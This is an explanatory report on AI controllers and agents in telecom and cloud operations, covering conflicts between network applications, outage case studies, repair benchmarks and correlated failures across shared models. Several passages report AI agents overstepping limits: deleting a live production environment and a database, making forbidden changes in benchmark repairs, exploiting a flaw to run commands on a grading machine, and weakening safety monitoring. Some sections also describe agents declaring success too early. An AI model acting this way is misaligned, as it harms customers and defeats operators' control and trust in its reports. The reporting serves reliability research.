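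Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) describe two main kinds of application in *PACIFISTA*. An rApp works on time scales longer than a second and might switch off a base station for the night. An xApp works on time scales between 10 milliseconds and one second and might move phones to a less busy cell. If an xApp acts every 100 milliseconds and an rApp once a minute, the xApp makes 600 decisions between rApp decisions. The rApp may then base its next step on averages that hide most of what happened.

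A single program that controlled everything could in principle avoid conflicts. Brach del Prever and colleagues consider this impractical because there are too many combinations of settings to search in real time. Ten possible settings in each of just 20 cells give 10²⁰ combinations. This is a good argument against a central program that finds the best combination, but a program would not need to find it to stop two applications from making conflicting changes to the same setting.

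### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the standards, distinguishes three kinds of conflict:

- **Direct conflict:** two applications control the same setting. For example, one raises a tower's transmit power to improve coverage while another lowers it to save energy.
- **Indirect conflict:** two applications control different settings that affect each other or the same result, and engineers can observe the connection. For example, one application lowers a tower's power while another changes the rule for switching phones to a neighboring cell. Both changes move the border between the cells.
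- **Implicit conflict:** the settings are connected in the same way, but engineers cannot observe the connection. For example, an application that speeds up video in one cell might increase interference in the next, where another application finds more dropped calls and no visible cause.

Indirect and implicit conflicts differ only in whether engineers know the connection that causes them. If a program learns that connection from data, an implicit conflict becomes an indirect one, which is easier to manage.

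The number of pairs that could conflict grows faster than the number of applications. With *n* applications there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 applications make 45 pairs and 40 make 780. Whether a pair conflicts may also depend on network conditions. An application that maximizes speed and one that saves energy may both use little capacity at night but clash when traffic rises in the evening, so a test in a quiet cell would miss the conflict.

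### A load balancer against a handover program

Suppose cell A has 60 users and should have no more than 50. A load balancer can move some of them to cell B by lowering the handover margin, the amount by which B's signal must exceed A's before a phone switches. In this example, each decibel of reduction moves five users. But switching earlier also causes more dropped calls, as it did in the simulation by Lobinger and colleagues.

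A second program tries to prevent dropped calls. It raises the margin whenever more than 2 percent of calls drop. Suppose that 1 percent drop at a margin of 3 decibels, 2 percent at 2 decibels and 4 percent at 1 decibel. The programs take turns:

| Round | Program that acts | Margin, fixed steps | Users in cell A | Margin, growing steps | Users in cell A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3 dB | 60 | 3 dB | 60 |
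| 1 | Load balancer | 1 dB | 50 | 1 dB | 50 |
| 2 | Handover program | 3 dB | 60 | 4 dB | 65 |
| 3 | Load balancer | 1 dB | 50 | 0 dB | 45 |
| 4 | Handover program | 3 dB | 60 | 5 dB | 70 |
| 5 | Load balancer | 1 dB | 50 | −1 dB | 40 |
| 6 | Handover program | 3 dB | 60 | 6 dB | 75 |

With fixed steps, the same ten users move back and forth indefinitely. If each round takes a minute, the two programs cause 600 handovers an hour with no lasting benefit. Yet each program's own records look good, because cell A becomes less crowded whenever the load balancer acts and fewer calls drop whenever the handover program acts.

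The steps grow here because each program is assumed to change the margin by one decibel more than the other just did. A learning controller might do something similar if its earlier corrections did not last. The swings then grow until the margin reaches a limit. At 6 decibels, phones may also stay connected to cell A after its signal has become too weak, so the handover program could cause the dropped calls it is supposed to prevent.

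No margin can satisfy both programs, because the load balancer needs 1 decibel or less and the handover program needs at least 2. Better coordination would stop the swings, but someone would still have to decide whether crowding or dropped calls matter more.

If the operator accepted 55 users in cell A, a margin of 2 decibels would meet both programs' goals. But if the programs changed the margin by 2 decibels at a time, they would keep jumping between 3 and 1. With steps of 1 decibel, they would stop at 2. Smaller steps can therefore prevent a conflict, but only when the goals are compatible.

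### The PACIFISTA experiments

PACIFISTA is a tool that tests applications in a safe environment before an operator installs them. Brach del Prever and colleagues from Northeastern University and Deutsche Telekom tried it on an emulator that reproduces radio conditions in part of Rome. The test network had one base station and six users, who shared 50 blocks of radio capacity among three classes of service.

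In their best-known example, one application gave high-speed data users a large share of the capacity, while another, to save energy, gave them only about 5 of the 50 blocks of capacity. Running alone, the first application delivered a median speed of about 4 megabits a second. When both ran together, the allocation swung back and forth and the median speed fell by about half. The network also used more capacity than it did with the energy saver alone, so neither application achieved its goal.

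In another comparison, the same two applications lost 31.8 percent. Two applications with similar settings lost 16.4 percent. The researchers also kept one application running for eight minutes and paired it with a different one every two minutes. The swings were larger when the two allocations differed more.

These results are weaker evidence about AI than they may seem, because the applications that caused the large losses contained no AI and did not react to the network. Each one drew a random allocation around a fixed average every quarter of a second. They overwrote each other's settings, but they could not respond to one another or escalate as in the growing-steps example.

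Some of the loss benefited other users. An application gave high-speed users less capacity but gave 51 percent more to users who need quick responses, and the data waiting to reach them fell by 84 percent. Whether this is a conflict or a better division of capacity depends on the operator's priorities.

The study also included three real AI controllers, which had learned by trial and error to pursue the same goals. PACIFISTA rates conflicts from 0 to 1 by comparing how applications perform in separate tests. It gave two pairs of the AI controllers 0.13 and 0.27 for their effect on speed, compared with 0.41 for the most mismatched random pair. These lower scores are encouraging for operators who can give all their controllers the same goals. But separate tests cannot show how two learning controllers would adapt to each other over weeks in the same network.

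An operator can use the scores to block risky combinations. With a conflict limit of 0.25, one of the random applications could run alongside only one of the other four. A limit of 0.5 allowed more combinations but also larger losses. The scores depend on how closely the test environment matches the real network, and the operator must judge how much conflict to tolerate when setting the limit.

### Managing conflicts in a running network

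Other researchers try to detect conflicts after applications are installed. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes a conflict manager inside the controller that handles xApps. One part compares performance measurements with their targets. When a measurement misses its target, a second part looks up which applications and settings affect it, then uses fixed rules or AI to classify the conflict. A third part selects a response.

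In the handover example, this manager would detect two applications changing the same margin. It could let the load balancer act only while fewer than 2 percent of calls drop. But it would react only after performance had worsened. It also relies on a record of which settings affect which results, so it could miss an implicit conflict, which involves a connection that may not be in that record.

AI may help to fill such gaps. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes GRAPHICA, a system that learns to predict all three kinds of conflict and identify the application responsible, even when some kinds are rare in its training data. This matters because a well-run network should produce few examples of serious conflict.

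*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) simulates a coverage application and an energy-saving application that both try to change a tower's transmit power. The proposed method protects a minimum strength for the signal that phones receive. This gives coverage priority in advance, because energy saving has to stop where coverage would suffer.

Developers could also train applications together so that they learn to cooperate. Brach del Prever and colleagues point out that this is difficult when competing companies train their products separately. They also note that a method for finding a compromise between applications had been tested only in simulations with a simplified network. Their own tool could not yet predict, before applications were installed, how much a conflict would reduce performance. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) addresses this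 problem.

### Conflicts between language-model agents

An xApp comes with a list of the settings it can change, so an engineer can look for overlaps before installing it. An AI agent with access to general tools may not have a short list like this. It might change a handover margin one day and a tower's power the next, depending on how it diagnoses the problem. Testing it against every other program would cover only the actions it took during the tests.

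An agent also uses a broader range of network data than a typical xApp, which could prevent some conflicts. One that tracks both crowding and dropped calls might find the 2-decibel margin by itself. Deutsche Telekom is building MINDR, a system of specialized agents that will work together across the radio network, the links between sites and the core. The company planned the first production releases for 2026. But agents that use broader data may also control more of the network, and a bad decision about the core can affect many more customers than one about a single cell.

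Agents from different companies also need to define terms the same way. If one agent reports a cell as "busy" at 70 percent load and another takes "busy" to mean 90 percent, the second may start an emergency response to ordinary traffic. The GSMA white paper on telecom agents lists inconsistent meanings and limited cooperation between suppliers among the weaknesses of existing systems. It recommends protocols that let agents exchange goals, limits and planned actions in a standard form.

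The white paper identifies requirements but does not measure how often agents conflict. Deutsche Telekom's announcements do not show this either, since they describe successful actions and a company has little reason to publicize conflicts between its agents.

### How sound agents can produce unsound results

Multi-agent systems theory gives a more general reason for concern. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behavior as behavior of a whole system that arises from interactions and cannot be deduced from the parts alone. The overall result can therefore be bad even if each agent behaves well, and judging it requires looking at the whole system.

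Darius and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, develop this idea in two scenarios. In an electricity market, trading agents could follow one another and make prices unstable, or keep prices high without agreeing to do so. In a welfare system, interactions among agents could gradually create an unofficial score for each citizen. Darius and colleagues name a 2025 study by Hammond and colleagues, which examines and categorizes many risks of multi-agent AI, as the closest to their own, but they concentrate on consequences for large parts of society.

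Controllers in a mobile network could cause a similar problem even if they all had the same goal, much as customers' agents could together overload a backup cloud region. Suppose six crowded cells surround a quiet one with room for 20 more users. If the load balancer in each crowded cell detects the free capacity and moves 10 users there, the quiet cell will receive 60.

The three AI controllers in the PACIFISTA study managed a single base station and had no neighbor to overload, so the study's low conflict scores do not show that a shared goal is enough to keep controllers from working against one another. A rule requiring each load balancer to reserve capacity at a neighboring station before moving users there would prevent the overload in this case.

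The general argument shows that such failures are possible, but not that they are common, because scenarios can't provide a failure rate. Darius and colleagues also acknowledge the converse, that bad behavior by one agent need not harm the whole system. The Flash Crash is stronger evidence because it happened, though the trading programs involved were much simpler than AI agents.

### Could a conflict spread?

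A conflict between two controllers would normally affect a few cells, and many customers might notice only a slower connection. It would cause a wide outage only if it overloaded something that many cells share.

Suppose the load balancer and the handover program from the example run in 10,000 cells, and a national holiday crowds them all at once. If the two programs move ten users a minute in each cell, the network would process 100,000 unnecessary handovers a minute, or about 1,700 a second. Neighboring base stations can arrange many handovers between themselves, which limits the load on the core. But if the core were already short of capacity, the extra messages might contribute to a failure, as floods of ordinary messages did at Rogers and on the FAA's network.

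The PACIFISTA tests could not show whether this would happen because they used only one base station, so no phone could move to another cell and no disturbance could spread. A useful experiment would need hundreds of cells, realistic crowds and a core network with limited capacity. Researchers could run it in simulation before any operator tried it on a network serving customers.

Operators will probably catch many conflicts early, because rapid changes are easy to spot. A simple alarm could detect a handover margin that changes 60 times an hour, even if it couldn't identify the programs responsible. Slow conflicts are harder to find. If an rApp undoes an agent's changes once a day, the pattern may look like the normal difference between daytime and nighttime traffic.

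### A coordinator can fail too

A conflict manager can prevent damage by checking requests from many applications before they reach the towers, but this also makes it a possible single point of failure. If the manager fails and blocks all changes, the towers keep their last settings. This may be harmless at three in the morning, but it could leave a stadium with nighttime capacity when a crowd arrives. If the manager fails and lets every request through, the applications can again make conflicting changes.

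A faulty rule in the manager could be worse than having no manager. If an update mistakenly ranked energy saving above coverage, towers everywhere could reduce their power even though every application was working correctly. Verizon's plan to use one company's controller nationwide makes this risk relevant, though an operator can run separate copies in each region and update them one at a time.

Operators can also prepare a simpler fallback for when the manager fails, in which towers accept changes to each setting from only one designated application. This rules out direct conflicts. In the handover example, the load balancer might lose access to the margin until engineers repaired the manager. Cell A would stay crowded, but its users would stop moving back and forth.

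## AI agents with access to production systems

The applications in the mobile network experiments could change only a short list of settings. Companies also use AI agents to assist engineers, and such an agent may have the same access as the engineer to production systems, which serve real customers. It may then be able to delete a database or a whole service.

Nobody has traced the outages at Rogers, Optus or the US air traffic network to an AI agent. The closest evidence comes from several contained cloud computing outages that agents contributed to, and from tests in which researchers break a system on purpose and ask an agent to repair it.

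### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, some AWS customers in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows what they spend on cloud services. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to change the system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

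An environment is the set of servers, databases and settings that a service runs on. Engineers often describe it in a template, which software can use to build a new copy. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to repair a test system, because no customers are using it. Doing the same in production stops the service until the new copy is ready, and the template cannot restore data that existed only in the old copy.

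Amazon stressed that the outage involved only one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer contacted the company about it. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objected that Cost Explorer had failed for AWS's entire Chinese division, which AWS runs separately from the rest. But the servers, storage and databases that customers rent kept working.

By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts. Amazon said a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account) gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. Employees told the Financial Times that the company's AI tools received the same permissions as the person using them. They also said the engineer had not needed a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

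### User error or AI error?

Amazon called the outage a user error that could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervening, and that the result was "entirely foreseeable". One way to test the two explanations is to change one part of the story at a time:

| Change | Would the outage still have happened? |
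|---|---|
| Same agent, narrower permissions | No, because the system would have refused the deletion |
| Same agent, but a second engineer reviews the plan | Probably not, if the reviewer noticed the deletion |
| Same permissions, but an engineer does the work by hand | Probably not, since few engineers would delete a live service to fix a fault |
| Same permissions, but a faulty script does the work | Possibly |

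Both explanations can be true. The outage required both a bad plan and permission to carry it out, so removing either would probably have prevented it. Another tool could have caused the same outage, as Amazon argued, but that does not mean it was equally likely to. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. Even if agents and engineers make mistakes at the same rate per change, an agent that makes ten times as many changes will make ten times as many mistakes.

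Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* points out that this change fits poorly with blaming the outage on a user. The criticism is fair because a missing review is a weakness in the company's procedures, not only one engineer's mistake.

A less disputed case involved the same two factors. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the site's network, services and a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He blamed himself for letting the agent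 both prepare and carry out the changes, which had removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion.

### Amazon's other disputed incidents

Three employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding assistant, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon replied that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson said the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. Too little information is public to judge what the assistant did.

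A larger dispute followed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. The company attributed the outage to a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that someone removed the reference to AI before the engineering meeting.

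Amazon answered that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

The accounts differ partly because Amazon was describing a single week's outages, while the original note covered a trend that went back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon's answer could be accurate for that week and still leave the longer trend unexplained. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied introducing any such requirement.

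In the wiki incident, a person trusted the AI tool's advice and acted on it. The tool itself changed nothing, so requiring a person to approve its actions would not have helped. Amazon also acknowledged that its systems had let the engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have.

Amazon's incidents became public because employees talked to reporters. A similar event at a telecom operator might stay private, especially if few customers noticed it. Operators have also only recently begun to let agents change live networks. Even if there were no public cases, that would therefore be weak evidence that agents are safe in telecom networks.

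### Tests of diagnosis and repair

Scores on operations tests have risen quickly, but they depend heavily on what counts as success. In *ITBench* (Jha, 2025), agents resolved only 11.4 percent of the scenarios in which a service had become unreliable. In a 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA*, agents must name the root cause from recorded evidence. When the test launched, the best model scored 47 percent, and Artificial Analysis now ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2 percent. These scores do not measure progress since the 2025 test, because naming a cause is a different task from repairing a running system.

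Repair tests also differ in how they check the result. AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, and the original ITBench accepts one if the alarm stops. An agent could pass either test with a repair that fails an hour later. SREGym, a newer test, requires that the fault is gone and the system is healthy. The best agents repair up to 78.5 percent of its faults.

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, set a stricter standard. They built 20 tasks on working business software, including an online store and a workplace chat system with 45 services. The agent has an hour to repair a fault while simulated customers keep using the system. The repair then has to pass two sets of checks:

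- **Outcome:** the service must stay fast and reliable during three more minutes of traffic.
- **Safety:** the repair must survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault. The agent must also have left protected data intact and changed nothing outside its permitted scope.

The best configuration used GPT-6 Astra and passed 64.3 percent of its trials. Averaged across all reasoning-length settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44 percent.

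Agents often failed even after carrying out the right repair. They typically took their first correct action within about three minutes, and in 1,638 of roughly 3,000 trials they completed every step of the reference solution, yet 41 percent of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped too early, for example while a queue of delayed requests was still draining. In most of the rest, the agent failed a safety check, often because it kept changing things. In 38 trials, the agent fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

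Agents that made no further changes after completing a repair passed 70 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those that did. The gap does not prove that the extra changes caused the failures, since an agent is more likely to keep working if the system still looks unhealthy. For the eight models with the same range of reasoning settings, moving from the lowest to the highest raised the pass rate only from 39 to 44 percent and more than doubled the cost.

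Stopping too early would be a particular problem in a metastable failure, because engineers might turn to other work after the agent reported success, even though the service was still overloaded.

Large outages also produce many alarms at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under these conditions by introducing about 60 faults into a running system within an hour. Around six were active at a time, and each lasted four to twelve minutes. Depending on the application, 39 to 76 percent of alarms could have come from more than one active fault. The agent started work every two minutes with a record of all alarms so far and its own notes.

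The study gave agents equal credit for linking a fault to its alarms, locating the cause and repairing it in time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. An agent that completed the first two steps for every fault but repaired none would have scored about 67, so even the best method often failed before the repair step. Agents almost never finished a repair while the fault was still active. The study deliberately set a much harsher pace than a normal day and used only two underlying models, so stronger models may do better.

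### Tests on networks

Agents have also improved at network tasks. In *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), agents averaged between 13 and 38 percent on large, realistic requests. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes NetArena's configuration tasks as limited to a single router. It gave agents several emulated routers that accept a manufacturer's real commands. The agent received a goal in plain language, such as sending traffic for certain addresses along a particular path, and had 20 turns to inspect the routers, change their settings and check the result.

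The best agent used DeepSeek V4 Pro and completed 85.2 percent of 480 tasks, but the study did not include the leading US models. With extended reasoning switched on, the DeepSeek agent's success rate fell to 73.8 percent, partly because it sometimes tried several actions in one turn, received an error message and submitted the task unfinished.

Some of the successes may include undetected mistakes. Liu and colleagues checked for unwanted behavior only where the instructions explicitly prohibited it, and they warn that an agent could pass every check while leaking routes or cutting off addresses outside the task. For example, an agent told to connect a company to two providers could pass and still create the kind of leak that Allegheny caused in 2019.

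Operators can avoid some of these errors by not letting agents write router settings directly. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) mentions Confucius, a multi-agent system in production use that sends actions through validated intermediate steps instead. Tests in which agents issue raw commands may therefore overstate how often systems like Confucius would fail.

### How often agents took harmful or forbidden actions

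An agent trying to repair an outage can make it worse by changing the wrong thing. In 448 of the 3,000 trials in Incident-Arena, or about 15 percent, the agent made a change that the task did not permit. Of the 439 cases with detailed records, 261 involved a change to a part of the system that did not have the fault. In another 57, the agent changed the right setting by too much.

Fu and colleagues also cite three other tests from 2026:

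| Test | Finding |
|---|---|
| R2Act, on failures in cloud services | After a correct diagnosis, models still chose an invalid repair in 39.5 to 62 percent of incidents |
| A test of coding agents with incomplete instructions | Agents went beyond their permitted actions in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs |
| DBA-Bench, on database faults | Human specialists repaired 93.4 percent of cases safely, compared with 17.9 percent for the best automated method |

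These percentages are not estimates of how often agents would cause outages, because researchers chose difficult faults or left the instructions vague on purpose, and many forbidden changes would do no harm. The database comparison is the most useful of the three because it includes people, and it suggests that specialists were far safer at that work. But it used only one kind of database, and the best agents may have improved since.

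Agents may also get around the limits their operators set. In an early version of Incident-Arena, an agent exploited a flaw in the test environment and gained the ability to run its own commands on the machine that graded it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions.

### What separates these failures from a cascade

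The AI agent Kiro had enough access to destroy Cost Explorer. The damage did not spread because its changes affected only one region and AWS's main services do not depend on Cost Explorer. A similar mistake could spread if an agent had wider permissions, if many copies of it made the same mistake, or if it worked on a shared control plane.

Wider permissions are dangerous mainly when they cover something other services depend on. If the engineer's role had covered Cost Explorer in all 39 regions, customers everywhere might have lost their spending reports, but their websites would have stayed up. A role that covered DynamoDB's address record could have allowed the same kind of deletion to cause an outage like the one in October 2025.

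Many copies of the same agent could do widespread damage even if each had access to only one region. Suppose a software update causes the same fault in all 39 regions, and a separate agent in each has a 5 percent chance of deciding to delete the service. If the agents decide independently, about two regions will lose the service on average. If they are identical and always make the same decision, there is a 95 percent chance that no region loses it and a 5 percent chance that all of them do. The average number of regions lost is the same, but identical agents could leave no working region to take over.

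Real copies would fall somewhere between these extremes. In Incident-Arena, GPT-6 agents often failed by running out of time, while agents using Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 more often failed by changing forbidden settings. This suggests that copies of one agent share some weaknesses, although the models ran in different software, which may explain part of the difference.

A single agent with access to a shared control plane can cause a widespread failure with one mistake. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns that one wrong network change can spread quickly and cause a large outage, as the deletion of a single filter did at Rogers. An agent that makes 100 changes a day and gets 99.9 percent of them right will make a mistake about every ten days. Few customers will notice if each mistake affects one cell, but if the agent edits the filters that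 protect the core, its first mistake could shut down the whole network. A high test score is therefore not enough to show that an agent is safe to use, because it does not measure how much of the network the agent can affect.

For telecom networks, this kind of access is the most important missing step. Deutsche Telekom's planned MINDR agents will come closer to it than RAN Guardian because they will also work on the core. The company requires a person to approve critical changes, but this will protect the core only if that person can check a change without relying on the agent's explanation.

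## Dependence on a few AI model suppliers

On January 15, 1990, about half the calls on AT&T's US long-distance network failed for nine hours. A minor equipment problem in New York started the failure, and it spread because all 114 of the company's long-distance switches ran the same faulty program. The switches' backup processors also ran that program, so they offered little protection.

The switches used conventional software with no AI. But AI agents at different companies can run on the same model, and a defect in that model could disable all of them, including agents meant to back each other up.

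### How the switches crashed one another

Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, reproduces a trade magazine's account by Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development. In mid-December, AT&T had installed an update that let each switch react faster when a neighbor came back into service. The failure then took four steps:

1. The New York switch detected a fault in some of its equipment. It stopped taking calls for four to six seconds while it reset, and notified the other switches.
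2. New York came back and sent out call requests. Under the new program, the first request meant that New York was working again, so each receiving switch began to update its records.
3. If a second request arrived during the update, it corrupted the receiving switch's data. That switch then shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem.
4. The second switch reset, came back and sent out call requests of its own, which crashed its neighbors in the same way.

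According to BTW Media's summary of AT&T's technical statement, two requests had to arrive within a hundredth of a second of each other to crash the main processor. The backup processor then took over, but another such pair could crash it too. *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995) traces the fault to a single misplaced command, but no published code confirms this.

Restarting a switch normally repairs it, but in this outage every restart could crash the neighboring switches again. AT&T stabilized the network late that evening by reducing the number of messages between switches, and returned to the old program the next day.

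The update had already run through the busy Christmas season, so a few more weeks of testing might not have exposed the fault. Keeping the old program on some switches would probably have helped more. If each recovering switch crashed 1.5 others on average, for example, keeping the old program on half of the switches would have cut that average to 0.75. This would have put *g* in the earlier feedback formula below 1, and the chain of crashes would have died out.

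The following year, several phone companies had outages within a few weeks of each other, and a million customers lost service in Pennsylvania. Time reported that the affected areas all used the same kind of signaling system. The supplier, DSC Communications, admitted that flaws in its software had triggered the outages. The companies had a common-mode fault because they had bought from the same supplier.

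### The arithmetic of shared failures

Engineers can estimate this kind of risk with a common-cause formula. Suppose each of *n* units fails with probability *p*, and a share *β* of those failures comes from causes that hit every unit at once. The probability that all the units fail together is then about

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With *p* = 0.001, the formula gives these results:

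| Units | No shared causes | *β* = 0.01 | *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 1 million billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If 10% of failures are shared, adding a third unit barely improves reliability, and adding a fifth unit helps even less. Reducing the shared fraction, *β*, is much more effective. But operators have only recently begun to use AI agents, so they have few failure records for estimating *β*.

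Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for extremely reliable software, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately programmed versions fail independently. Confirming a failure rate of 1 in a billion, for example, would take billions of tests.

### Who supplies the models

At least two major companies use Google's Gemini models in their network operations. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that Nokia would build six Gemini agents into Nokia Assurance Center, its software for finding and fixing network faults. Converge Digest's *Nokia and Google Cloud Bring Agentic AI to Telco NetOps* (2026) gave September as the planned launch date. Nokia is also connecting Gemini to Network as Code, a platform that lets other companies' software use network functions. The platform has more than 70 partners,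 according to Nokia's *From network APIs to network AI agents*.

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian also runs on Gemini. A defect in one family of models could therefore affect both an operator's own agent and the agents in a supplier's product. An operator that used the two might not realize they could fail together.

Operators can also share a cloud provider, a data platform or a chip maker. IEEE ComSoc's *TM Forum's DTW Ignite 2026* (2026) describes several such links:

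| Supplier | What it provides | Who uses it or plans to |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The cloud for Nokia's autonomous network software | Nokia and its customers |
| NVIDIA | Chips for running AI alongside radio functions | Nokia, T-Mobile US, SoftBank, Vodafone |
| Databricks | A common data platform, so far only as a trial | Nokia |
| Huawei | Most of the AI chips for a planned national computing network | China Mobile, China Telecom |

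(The blog used an AI search tool for some of its research, so these details are less certain than the companies' own announcements.)

Partnership announcements name partners but don't state how many networks use each model, so they don't show market shares. Even a count of customers could mislead, because a model that edits routes for one large operator matters more to the network than one that writes reports for 50 operators. The share of automatic network changes that depend on each model would be a more useful measure.

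If companies use the same AI model supplier, an outage or a change in the model's behavior after an update can affect all of them at once. Using different suppliers reduces both risks, but different models can still make the same mistake.

### When the supplier's service stops

A network can keep running after it loses access to an AI model. Engineers review the Nokia agents' recommendations before critical actions, according to ISE Magazine's *Google Cloud and Nokia Launch Gemini-Powered AI Agents for Telecom Networks*. If Gemini were unavailable, they would have to diagnose faults by hand, but calls would continue. The effect would be greater if a closed control loop needed the model for each decision. Nokia's Vivek Jaiswal told Fierce Network that the agents bring "a certain amount of autonomy" (*Nokia, Google Cloud unleash Gemini-powered AI agents to fix telco network headaches*, 2026),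 so such loops may become more common.

Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 also took down AI services, although the fault was not in their models. The outage came too early to show much about telecom networks, because Nokia's Gemini agents were still ten months from their planned launch and Deutsche Telekom put RAN Guardian into service that same month.

An agent would also lose access to its model if it connected through a network that had failed, as Rogers's core network did. As a backup, the operator could keep a smaller model on its own computers, in addition to an out-of-band connection.

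A second supplier works well as a backup for one operator, but less well when all operators switch to it at once. Suppose three suppliers handle 50, 30 and 20 percent of all agents' work, and each uses 80 percent of its capacity. If the largest fails, the other two have room for only a quarter of its work. If the three had equal shares and one failed, the other two could absorb half of its work. A supplier's market share therefore affects how well its customers can recover, as well as how many of them lose service.

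### When an updated model behaves differently

A supplier can update a model for many customers within days. If the new version makes worse decisions, the customers' networks make the same mistakes at the same time, even if the companies have no other connection.

A model update can improve performance on average and still harm some customers. Suppose a new version diagnoses more faults correctly but restarts equipment more readily. That would suit an operator whose routers restart in seconds, but one whose routers take 20 minutes could lose service during each restart.

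Operators can reduce this risk by staying on the old version while they test the new one on past faults. This is harder if they buy agents as an online service, because they may not control when the model changes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that developers need to measure again how independent two models are whenever either one changes. An update could make the models' mistakes more similar even if each became more accurate.

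### Separately written programs that failed together

Engineers have long hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program from the same requirements. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random cases.

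Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was correct more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, this would have happened only about 126 times.

One shared mistake involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one point between the other two is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The students had worked separately but found the same part of the problem difficult.

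Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not apply to other programs, and theirs were far smaller than a telecom operator's software. Supporters of N-version programming also criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the requirements.

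Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that voted averaged 131 failures. If the programs had failed independently, the group's average would have been below one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

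### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of test results:

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
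| Same wrong answer, by chance | 33% | 12.7% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 60% | 42.3% |

Choosing a different supplier removes only a small part of this overlap. Models on HuggingFace agreed about 30 percentage points more often than chance, but sharing a developer accounted for just 6.6 of those points with other features held constant. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

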